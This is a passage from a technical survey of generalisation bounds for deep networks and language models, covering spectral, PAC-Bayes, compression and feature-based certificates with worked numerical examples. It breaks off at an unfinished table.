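Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this kind for deep networks. The spectral norm ‖Wₖ‖ of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. With the usual activation function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, the whole network can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the product of these norms. Suppose inputs have length at most R. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error rate exceeds the share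 of training examples with a margin below γ by at most

(R/(γ√n)) · ∏‖Wₖ‖ · (Σ(‖Wₖ − Zₖ‖₂,₁/‖Wₖ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here Zₖ is the layer's matrix before training, and the norm with subscript 2,1 adds up the lengths of a matrix's columns. The margin is the correct class's score minus the next highest score. Dividing by γ prevents the bound from changing when a layer's weights are merely rescaled. For example, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the scores and the margins but leaves the network's decisions the same.

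For a network of five layers with spectral norm 2, R = γ = 10 and n = 60,000, the expression comes to 14.6, or 1,460%, if training moves each layer by 20 in the 2,1 norm. With 1,024 columns per layer, that is a change of only about 0.02 per column. With ten such layers the expression is about 1,300, because the product of the norms grows exponentially with depth. Reducing the five-layer figure to 100% would take almost 13 million examples. A bound based only on depth and width, of order depth × width/√n, gives about 21 for the five-layer network, so including the norms tightens the bound very little here.

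Other bounds don't include width explicitly. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list one by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir that uses the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. For a typical random starting matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, it is about 32, while the spectral norm is about 2. The product of the Frobenius norms over five such layers is 32⁵, or about 34 million. The bound's value therefore still depends on width, and Nagarajan and Kolter classify it as "very large".

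Transformers, the networks behind language models, have the same problem. Even if each of the 12 blocks in the smallest GPT-2 model at most doubled distances, the product of the 12 factors would be 4,096. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) write in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* that standard uniform-convergence bounds for models such as GPT-2 and Gemma are typically vacuous.

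### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound could be far too large and still be informative if it fell at the same rate as the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether this happens on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n.

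As a result, the spectral bound and a similar one by Neyshabur and others grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error falls to less than a third of its earlier value, while the bounds become more than six times as large. Using the median margin instead of a margin of 10 lowers the growth rate only to n^0.48, and it counts half of the training set as insufficiently separated.

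The result depends on how the network is trained. The bounds were better with larger batches. For a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, they stayed nearly constant, even though the test error fell as n^(−0.35).

Zhang and colleagues had already found a simpler case in which the norm is a poor guide. On MNIST, a kernel method that fits every training label exactly had a test error of 1.2% and a weight norm of about 220. After a standard preprocessing step the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose to 390. (Preprocessing may also change the length of the feature vectors, so the norm alone doesn't determine the bound.)

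### Large comparisons of complexity measures

A measure that is useless as a bound could still help to explain generalisation if networks with smaller values of it had smaller gaps between training and test error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size. Each setting took three values, which gave 2,187 combinations. They trained each network to about the same low training loss, so that differences in fit would not explain differences in the gap.

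They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which compares all pairs of networks. τ is 1 if the measure always ranks the network with the larger gap higher, −1 if it always ranks it lower, and 0 if the ranking is no better than chance. Without ties, the share of correctly ranked pairs is (1 + τ)/2.

| Measure | τ | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 23% |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | 37% |
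| Norm of all weights | 0.073 | 54% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 74% |

The spectral bound did much worse than chance. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in these experiments, but the product of spectral norms tends to grow with depth. The path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products, did better. Sharpness did best. It measures the smallest change to the weights that pushes the training error above 10%.

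A high τ can be misleading, because a measure that only detected depth would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ among networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. On this average, the score falls to 0.11 for the depth-only measure but stays at 0.311 for the path norm and 0.516 for sharpness.

Averages can also hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same collection in many separate experimental conditions. Each measure had at least one condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

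The path norm is also sensitive to training details that hardly affect the network's performance. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 network on pictures of clothing. They first used a learning rate of 0.01 and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest samples and fell as the sample grew. With the Adam optimiser and the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and changed direction as the sample grew. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million. The test error barely changed across these settings.

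One reason is that many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis prove that a suitable training schedule can make these weights arbitrarily large while the network computes the same function at every step. Any measure based on the raw size of the weights then grows too. A related sharpness measure was more stable, but its value was almost the same for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images, whose test errors differ widely.

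Some researchers would reply that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, since the optimiser influences which of many perfect fits training finds. Zhang and Louis agree when changing the optimiser changes the predictions, but they object to measures that shift by orders of magnitude when the test error does not. They recommend that anyone proposing a measure report how it responds to such changes in training.

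### Is a better measure possible?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no generalisation measure can be accurate in every case if it depends only on the training set, the trained predictor and the hypothesis class. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common photographs and the hypothesis class can label them in every possible way. Training uses 5,000 of them and returns a predictor f that labels all 5,000 correctly.

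If f is the true rule, its expected loss is zero. But the labels of the unseen photographs could equally be coin tosses, as in the "no free lunch" theorem, and then its expected loss is at least about 25%. The sample and the predictor are the same in both cases, so the measure has the same value and must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in at least one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that such failures affect a large share of combinations of algorithm and distribution.

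The argument does not rule out a measure that also uses a full description of the training algorithm. For such measures, Gastpar and colleagues find a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how accurately its loss can be estimated. In one example with 11 labels, every predictor in the class is either perfect or wrong on 10/11 of inputs. If an algorithm is good at learning one part of this class, then for any estimate of its loss there is a distribution on which the estimate comes within 0.45 of the true value with probability at most 0.6. Flipping a coin between the two possible values already succeeds half the time.

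These theorems imply that a bound can be tight in every case only if it comes with assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm. They still allow a bound to be tight for a particular network on particular data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may not consider tightness in every case important, and that people disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover.

### Counting only what training reaches

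Nagarajan and Kolter show that uniform convergence can fail even when we use both assumptions at once, which seems to give it the best chance of working. They fix the distribution and the algorithm, and remove from the class every predictor that this algorithm would never return. Their example is simple enough to calculate by hand.

Each input consists of a signal and noise. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is a list of D independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 32/D, drawn independently of the label. The classifier is linear, with weights that start at zero. Training takes a single gradient step, which adds y times the input for each of the n training examples. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of yᵢ times the noise of example i.

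The classifier is right when its score, y times its output, is positive. The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to the score on every input. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the rest of the score is as follows.

- On a new example, the noise is almost at right angles to the noise weights. It contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation of about 1, so the score is negative only about 0.004% of the time.
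- On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise, whose squared length is about 32. The score is about 4 + 32 = 36.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier is wrong.

Let S be the training sample and S′ the same sample with all the noise negated. The classifier trained on S makes no errors on S and almost none on new data, but it misclassifies every example in S′. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, S′ is as likely a sample as S.

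The tightest possible uniform bound can exclude a set of unusual samples with total probability δ = 5% and cover only the classifiers that training returns on the remaining samples. It must limit the absolute difference between expected and empirical loss for every one of these classifiers on every remaining sample.

Each of four conditions fails with probability at most 5%: S is not discarded, S′ is not discarded, the classifier trained on S has an expected loss of at most some small ε, and that classifier misclassifies all of S′. At least 80% of samples S therefore meet all four. For any such S, the classifier belongs to the class and the bound must hold on S′. The classifier's expected loss is at most ε and its loss on S′ is 1, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε to cover the gap. A uniform bound discards the same samples for every classifier, so it cannot avoid this by discarding S′ for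 this classifier alone.

On S′, the empirical loss is far above the expected loss. This is harmless, because a generalisation bound only has to rule out an empirical loss far below the expected loss. That cannot happen for any classifier in this class, since their expected losses are all tiny. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided uniform bound, but point out that existing techniques bound the difference in both directions.

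The three-term bound also fails here, even though it is one-sided. Suppose we give each example in a sample a random sign, reverse the noise of every example with a plus sign, and train on the result. The trained classifier is wrong on the original versions of exactly those examples, so its losses match the signs perfectly, with 1 for each plus and 0 for each minus. The Rademacher complexity of the loss class is therefore about ½, its largest possible value, and the complexity term is about 100 percentage points. Discarding unusual samples hardly changes this, because the altered sample has the same distribution as the original. Limiting the norm of the weights doesn't help either. The norm grows like √n, and with a margin of 36 the norm formula gives a complexity term of about 1.9 for every sample size.

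### The same failure in a neural network

To show that this can happen in ordinary training, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to decide which of two spheres an input lies on. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, and the spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples n grew from 4,096 to 65,536, the network's test error fell roughly like 1/√n.

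Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training example straight onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. Its decision boundary lies between the spheres almost everywhere, but near each training example it bends far enough to put the nearest point on the other sphere in the wrong class. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities near the training data. These irregularities cause few errors on new data, but they make the class of trained networks look extremely rich.

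The evidence for this conjecture is limited to a few artificial problems. Nagarajan and Kolter also note that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats this reservation.

Their result is consistent with the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability requires success on every distribution, while their result concerns the failure of uniform convergence for one algorithm on one distribution. The algorithm can do well on that distribution for reasons unrelated to the class as a whole.

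### Replacing the trained predictor with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that one can apply uniform convergence to a different predictor, called a surrogate, and then compare it with the trained one. For a surrogate Q, the average gap of the trained predictor f̂ is the average of

[L(f̂) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + [L̂(Q) − L̂(f̂)].

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence, over a class that contains Q but need not contain f̂. The last bracket measures how much worse the surrogate Q fits the sample than f̂ does.

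In the linear example of Nagarajan and Kolter, the surrogate Q can be the trained classifier without its noise weights. The signal weights are 2nu for every sample, so the surrogate's class contains a single predictor and has zero complexity. The surrogate makes no mistakes on the sample, and the trained classifier's expected loss is about 0.004 percentage points higher than the surrogate's. The sum is tiny, but the first bracket comes from a direct calculation with Gaussian noise, not from uniform convergence.

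Negrea and colleagues give two other examples. In one, inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The trained classifier is wrong only on the strings made by reversing every bit of a training input. Its expected loss is at most n/2²ᵈ, but it misclassifies every input in the sample made up of these reversed strings, so a uniform bound on the trained classifiers is nearly vacuous.

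The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training input with random bits. This leaves the average expected loss unchanged and raises the training loss only slightly. It also makes the surrogate unlikely to be wrong on the opposite sample, because it no longer encodes the opposites' exact locations. For strings of 40 bits and 1,000 examples, the resulting bound on the average gap is above 200% when k is 12, but only 0.7% when k is 20.

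The other example is linear regression with noisy labels and more features than training examples. The trained predictor has the smallest weight norm of all those that fit the noisy labels exactly. Earlier work by Bartlett, Long and others had shown that its expected squared error can still approach the noise variance σ², the lowest possible value. This is called benign overfitting. It roughly requires the inputs to have very many directions of small variance, across which the fitted noise can spread without adding much error.

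Here the surrogate is the predictor that the same method would find if the labels had no noise. Its empirical loss on the noisy sample is about σ², and the other two brackets tend to zero under the conditions of the earlier work. The total therefore approaches σ², as it should. (The first version of the paper claimed slightly weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found an error in it.)

The surrogates show that uniform convergence can play a part in explaining why such predictors do well. This doesn't contradict Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, which concerns classes that contain the trained predictor. Negrea and colleagues prove the same kind of failure in both of their examples. Their method requires finding a suitable surrogate for each problem and knowing things a practitioner doesn't, such as the labels without noise. They don't construct a surrogate for a deep network trained on real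 images.

### Uniform bounds for exact fits

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) keeps the trained predictor in the class but, for each sample, bounds the largest expected loss among only those predictors in the class that fit the sample exactly. This avoids the problem with reversed noise. A classifier trained on S makes mistakes on S′, so the bound does not cover it when S′ is the sample.

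The setting is again linear regression with many features, and the inputs must be Gaussian. The bound holds for any class of weight vectors and depends on the class's Gaussian width, which is the average, over random normal vectors, of the largest inner product with a member of the class. For weight vectors of limited length, the bound recovers the result that the test error of the smallest-norm exact fit can approach the noise variance. It also covers exact fits whose norm is close to the smallest, and gives a new result for the exact fit whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values.

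Showing that the error approaches σ² when labels are noisy requires precise constants. A bound that is too large by a factor of two would level off at 2σ², however much data there was. In the usual derivation of the three-term bound, symmetrisation alone introduces a factor of about two.

Koehler and colleagues therefore disprove the broader claim that norm-based uniform bounds cannot explain good predictions from a model that fits noise exactly. Because Koehler and colleagues' guarantee covers only exact fits, two-sided bounds still fail. The evidence from deep networks also stands, since their norms grow with the sample size and change with the optimiser. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds a network's error by how well its last-layer features separate the classes, without measuring the weights.

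## Bounds that replace the complexity term

The bound for a predictor fixed in advance has no complexity term, and a trained network counts as fixed in advance for any photographs not used in its training. If the nursery keeps some labelled photographs out of training, it can bound the network's error rate by the error rate on those photographs plus a slack term.

### A fresh test set

For a fixed classifier, the number of mistakes on M independent test photographs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M tosses of a biased coin. The sharpest test-set bound uses this distribution directly. After k mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is the largest rate at which k or fewer mistakes have probability at least δ. For 10 mistakes on 200 photographs and δ = 0.05, this limit is 8.3%, compared with 9.7% from the relative-entropy form of the slack and 13.7% from Hoeffding's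 inequality.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. A network that gets 4.3% of them wrong has an expected error rate below 4.7%, with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network, which is doubtful because researchers have shared them for years.

The method has two drawbacks. First, the test photographs can't be used for training, which matters little with 60,000 images but a lot with 30. If the nursery sets aside 10 of 30 photographs and the classifier gets all 10 right, the upper limit on its error rate is still 26%, and the classifier had only 20 photographs to learn from. Second, a test-set bound doesn't explain why a network generalises. It holds whether the network learned something about leaves or memorised its training set, although the measured error would differ.

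### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds allow the same data to serve for training and for the guarantee. They apply to a random predictor, which draws a model from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Q is called the posterior, and training may choose it in any way. The prior P, another distribution over models, has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Let L(Q) and L̂(Q) be the expected and empirical loss averaged over Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

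kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n,

where kl is the relative entropy between two error rates, as in the sharper slack terms. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) when f is drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models that have little probability under P.

The proof doesn't involve the largest gap in a class. For one fixed model f, the quantity exp(n·kl(L̂(f), L(f))) has a mean of at most 2√n over samples. P doesn't depend on the sample, so the average of this quantity over P also has a mean of at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, that average is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. To get from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that, for any function φ and any Q,

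average of φ under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of exp(φ) under P).

Setting φ = n·kl(L̂(f), L(f)), where kl is the relative entropy, bounds the average of kl(L̂(f), L(f)) over f drawn from Q. Because kl is convex, kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) is no larger than this average, so the same bound applies to it. The step from P to Q holds for every Q at once, so Q can be chosen during training by minimising the bound.

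The table gives the upper limit on L(Q) for an empirical loss of 8%, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| KL(Q‖P) | Upper limit on the expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 25.4% |
| 5,000 | 54.8% |

Even at a divergence of zero, the 2√n makes the result slightly worse than the 8.7% from a test set of the same size. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, prove that no choice within the standard proof can do better than replacing ln(2√n/δ) with ln(1/δ). That would match the relative-entropy test-set bound, but not the sharper binomial one. They also tested the bounds on artificial problems with 30 to 60 examples, where holding data back does the most harm. They tuned the prior, the learning method and the form of the bound to make the guarantees as tight as possible. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with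 the relative-entropy test-set bound, but the binomial bound gave better guarantees.

For a neural network, P is usually a normal distribution centred on the starting weights, and Q is one centred on the trained weights. If both have standard deviation σ in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ². For a distance of 10, the divergence is 5,000 at σ = 0.1 and 556 at σ = 0.3. Increasing σ therefore lowers the divergence, but it also raises L̂(Q), because that loss is measured with noisy weights.

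On MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound of about 17% in 2017 for a network with a test error of about 2.5%. By 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and others had obtained a bound of about 2.3% for a network with a test error of 1.4%. Göring and colleagues, who list these results, point out that both bounds apply to a network with random weights rather than the one people would normally use.

Another way to reduce the divergence is to train the prior on part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) leaves this method aside, because on tasks like CIFAR-10 it becomes a more complicated equivalent of an ordinary train–test split. An experiment by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, supports this. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on 60–70% of the CIFAR-10 training data, used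 it as the centre of the prior and trained further on the rest. The result had a test error of 11.3% and a certificate of 14.0%, but the divergence was only 1.6. The posterior had hardly moved from the prior, so nearly all the learning came from the data used to train the prior.

### Compression bounds

If Q puts all its probability on a single model f, the divergence is ln(1/P(f)). The bound is then essentially the union bound with δ divided unequally among the models, so that f gets P(f)·δ. Compression bounds set each model's share by its file size.

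Suppose the nursery decides in advance how to write models as computer files, in such a way that no file is the beginning of another. If a file of b bits gets the share 2⁻ᵇ, the shares add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in this format satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a file of 100 bytes adds 16.7 percentage points to the training error. A file of one megabyte adds about 1,700, so an ordinary network has to be compressed heavily. The usual methods are to round the weights to a few levels and to restrict training to a small number of directions. A random seed of a few bytes can specify the starting weights and the directions. The bound then applies to the compressed model, and any accuracy lost in compression raises L̂(f).

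Unlike Rademacher complexity, file size distinguishes real labels from random ones. If a network fits the training labels perfectly, its file and the images are enough to reproduce every label. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, the file therefore nearly always needs about 166,000 bits or more, and the bound then exceeds 100%. Real labels follow a pattern, so a network that fits them can have a much shorter file.

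Sample compression describes a model by listing training examples from which the training program can rebuild it. Specifying which 100 of 10,000 examples to use takes about 100 bytes. The bound is then the error on the other 9,900 examples plus 17.0 percentage points.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is usually the cross-entropy per token. Smoothing the predictions caps this loss, which allows a compression bound to be applied. The bound is vacuous if it exceeds the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

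Because the tokens of a text are not independent, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as the examples. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the models had to fit in extremely small files. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these models generated ungrammatical text.

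Lotfi and colleagues instead use the number of tokens as the sample size n in the bound. They compare each token's loss with the loss expected from a fresh draw of that token after the same preceding text. Given that text, the difference has mean zero, like the steps in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, so the differences mostly cancel even though the tokens depend on each other.

Ordinary rounding is therefore enough. At two bits each, LLaMA2-70B's 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits. Lotfi and colleagues evaluated the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, for which the square root in the bound is about 0.20. If smoothing limits the loss to a range of 18 bits, the bound adds about 3.6 bits per token to the empirical loss. By comparison, guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 15 bits per token.

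This bound applies to the rounded model's average loss on new tokens that follow texts already in the dataset, not to its loss on new texts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this average loss is still informative, since many different tokens can follow a given text. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of different sizes by drawing the new tokens from another language model. The estimates had a correlation of 97.9% with the models' average accuracy on other tasks.

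Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tighten the token-level bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. Let C be the description length per token, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), and V the size of the vocabulary. Leaving out small terms, the rounded and smoothed model's expected loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

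C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss added by rounding),

where Σ measures the variation of the loss. In their typical example, the model has 20 training tokens per weight and three bits per weight, so C is about 1/9. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats in total. The training loss is about 2 nats and the vacuous level about 11, so the bound of 3.8 is informative but far from tight. It allows the typical probability given to the correct token to be six times lower on new tokens than on the training data.

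They evaluated this bound on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, but excluded the largest because its weights did not round properly. The bound improved with model size because the loss varied less and rounding did less damage. C stayed constant because the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of weights.

Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information training transfers from the data to the model. For each token, they took the loss when training reached it, subtracted the final model's loss, and added up the differences. This total grew only like the square root of the number of weights, so per token it shrinks as models grow. For the Pythia models it was a worse measure than counting bits, but the trend suggests it becomes better at around 20 to 30 billion weights. They acknowledge that this approach derives low complexity from the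 shape of the training curve without explaining that shape.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure complexity inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They treat the language model and the autoencoder as fixed, and count only the ways to choose which dictionary features may be used. On 70,000 fresh sequences, they certify a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, where guessing gives 15.62, and at most 13.60 for Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97.

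The measured losses were about 7.4 and 6.4 bits, so most of the remainder is slack. For GPT-2, the slack comes largely from a rough estimate of the number of possible feature selections. The selection keeps 24,399 of 24,576 features, and listing the 177 omitted features takes far fewer bits than listing the kept ones. With the exact count, the same theorem would give about 9.3 bits. Since both networks are fixed, Hoeffding's inequality alone would add less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept that this simpler bound is tighter, but prefer their own because it relates generalisation to the features in use.

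People often keep a language model fixed and train only a small classifier on its features. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports reasonably tight guarantees for such classifiers on Gemma and other models in a hate speech detection experiment.

### Prompts and reinforcement learning

A prompt is a very short description of a classifier if the language model that reads it is fixed. A language model can serve as the prior, so that P(f) is the probability it gives to the text of the prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applies this to prompts for recognising hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using at most 160 labelled comments per prompt.

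Their best bound was an error rate of 46.8% at 90% confidence, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. The prior came from a language model that had first read a short description of the task. A longer prompt that they had optimised only for accuracy had a test error of 14.1% and a bound of 163%, because such specific text is much less probable under the prior. For comparison, if the shorter prompt misclassified about 13% of 160 fresh comments, as it did in training, a test-set bound would be 17%.

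Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify models that learned from automatically checked answers, such as solutions to maths problems or programs that have to pass tests. Because the original model, Qwen3.5-4B, is fixed, only the change to it needs a description. They first train a "teacher" with an ordinary number of adjustable weights, then train a "student" with far fewer to imitate it, and finally round the student's weights to five levels. The bound depends only on the student's final file and its results, not on the teacher's size.

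Language models choose their answers partly at random, which adds a second source of variation. Zhu and colleagues generate the random numbers independently of the model. Each answer is then a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the model, so the usual proof applies. With 64 answers per question, the part of the bound that accounts for this randomness was negligible.

If the change to the model takes 6,000 bits to describe, the penalty for description length is 7.6 percentage points with 456,285 maths problems and 3.2 points with the 2.5 million database queries of another task.

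The bounds are lower limits on accuracy at 95% confidence. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, they were within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's accuracy. They apply only to the rounded student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and not to the teacher. The guarantee also requires the original model to be independent of the training questions, which is hard to check for public questions because the model may have been trained on them earlier.

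### Certifying a network through its features

Göring and colleagues certify an ordinary trained network without compressing it or adding noise to its weights. They use a nearest-neighbour classifier on the features that the network passes to its last layer. It labels a new image by a majority vote among the k training images with the closest features. If images of the same class lie close together in feature space, the classifier makes few mistakes.

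They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into five parts of 10,000. For each part, they train a "fold network" on the other 40,000 images and build a nearest-neighbour classifier from its features. The held-out part is then a test set for both. The network trained on all 50,000 images can make a mistake only if at least one of the following happens:

- the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong,
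- the nearest-neighbour classifier and the fold network disagree,
- the fold network and the full network disagree.

The full network's error rate is therefore at most the sum of the three probabilities. Göring and colleagues estimate the first two on the held-out part and the last on the standard test images, without using their labels. Each estimate has its own relative-entropy slack and its own share of δ. The certificate is the smallest resulting sum across the five parts and seven values of k, and it holds with an overall confidence of 95%.

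| Network and data | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% |

A bound of 12.4% on CIFAR-10 is strong for an unmodified network, and Göring and colleagues know of no earlier non-vacuous bound for such a network on CIFAR-100. But the test-set bound for the same ResNet-50, which also uses the labels of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, is below 4.7%.

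Using the nearest-neighbour classifier makes the certificate looser. The fold network is also fixed with respect to the held-out images, so one could measure its error on them directly, and that error can't exceed the sum of the first two rates. The nearest-neighbour classifier is still useful for diagnosis, because it shows whether errors come from the features, the last layer or unstable training.

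However, the three terms Göring and colleagues give for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 don't add up to their stated total of 12.4%. The terms are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which sum to 8.7%, and the appendix contains no other breakdown. If these are the measured rates before slack, the formula gives 11.7%, which is still too low. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the three terms do add up to the stated 99.3%. The ResNet-50 total may well be right, but its breakdown is unreliable evidence about where the errors come from.

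The method also separates the quality of a network's features from how well its last layer uses them. As Göring and colleagues widened a ResNet-18, its test error peaked near the width at which it could just fit the training data. The nearest-neighbour classifier's error fell steadily, and only its disagreement with the network peaked, so the features were already good at that width but the last layer used them badly.

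### Frozen features and the size of the test set

If the features come from a network trained on other data, they count as fixed and only the nearest-neighbour error remains. The certificate then applies to the nearest-neighbour classifier, not to the network's own last layer. Göring and colleagues use 80% of the target images as neighbours and the rest for evaluation. With DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, they certify an error rate of at most 1.4% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they certify at most 23.1%, and the measured error is 20.9%.

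As in any test-set bound, the number of weights has no direct effect. A version of DINOv2 with more than three times as many weights gets almost the same ImageNet certificate, 23.5%. By contrast, a ResNet-18 with random weights gets 65.8% on CIFAR-10, while the same architecture trained on ImageNet gets 20.1%.

On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images for the same 1,000 classes, the gap between measured error and certificate was 5.5 points instead of 2.2. Göring and colleagues attribute this to the harder setting, but their formula gives a different explanation. The relative entropy between the measured error and the certificate may be at most

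[ln(7/0.05) + ln(n + 1)]/n,

where n is the number of evaluation images and 7 is the number of values of k. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, which leaves 10,000 for evaluation, and the formula gives a gap of 2.2 points at an error of 20.9%. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, which leaves 2,000, and the gap is 5.5 points at the measured error of 37.5%. With 10,000 evaluation images and the same 37.5% error, it would be only 2.6. Of the additional 3.3 points, about 2.9 therefore come from the smaller sample.

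ImageNet-V2's smaller size may also explain part of its higher error, since the classifier has only about eight possible neighbours per class there, compared with about 40 on ImageNet.

### Destroying the class geometry

Good features and low test error could both result from some other property of training. To test whether the features themselves affect test error, Göring and colleagues trained networks with six hidden layers on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In every hidden layer, they penalised similarity between the features of images with the same label. This pushes those features apart without directly restricting the network's outputs.

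Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level of guessing. The nearest-neighbour classifier also got worse. The same happened with four activation functions, although the timing varied.

This is better evidence than a correlation across networks, because the experimenters changed the features themselves. It also shows that a network can keep fitting its training labels after its features stop being useful for new images. The experiment supports a causal role for the grouping of classes but does not isolate it, because such a strong penalty in every layer may also damage other properties of the features. The experimenters also ran each activation function only once, on one dataset.

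Another experiment, by Göring and colleagues, suggests why bounds based on noisy weights tend to be loose. When they added random noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18, the network's accuracy fell to 67%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same noisy features still reached 84%. The last layer was more sensitive to noise than the features were, and a PAC-Bayes bound for the whole network has to account for the sensitivity of both.

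### Certifying a network through a second model

Bazinet and colleagues also measure disagreement, but they train a separate surrogate model that is easier to certify. The target network's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the probability that the two models disagree. Negrea and colleagues' surrogates required a new calculation for each problem, whereas estimating this disagreement needs only unlabelled images that neither model has used.

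Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of surrogate for a small convolutional network with 0.5% test error on MNIST and a ResNet-18 with 5.8% test error on CIFAR-10. The table gives the certificates for these target networks at 99% confidence.

| How the surrogate is certified | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
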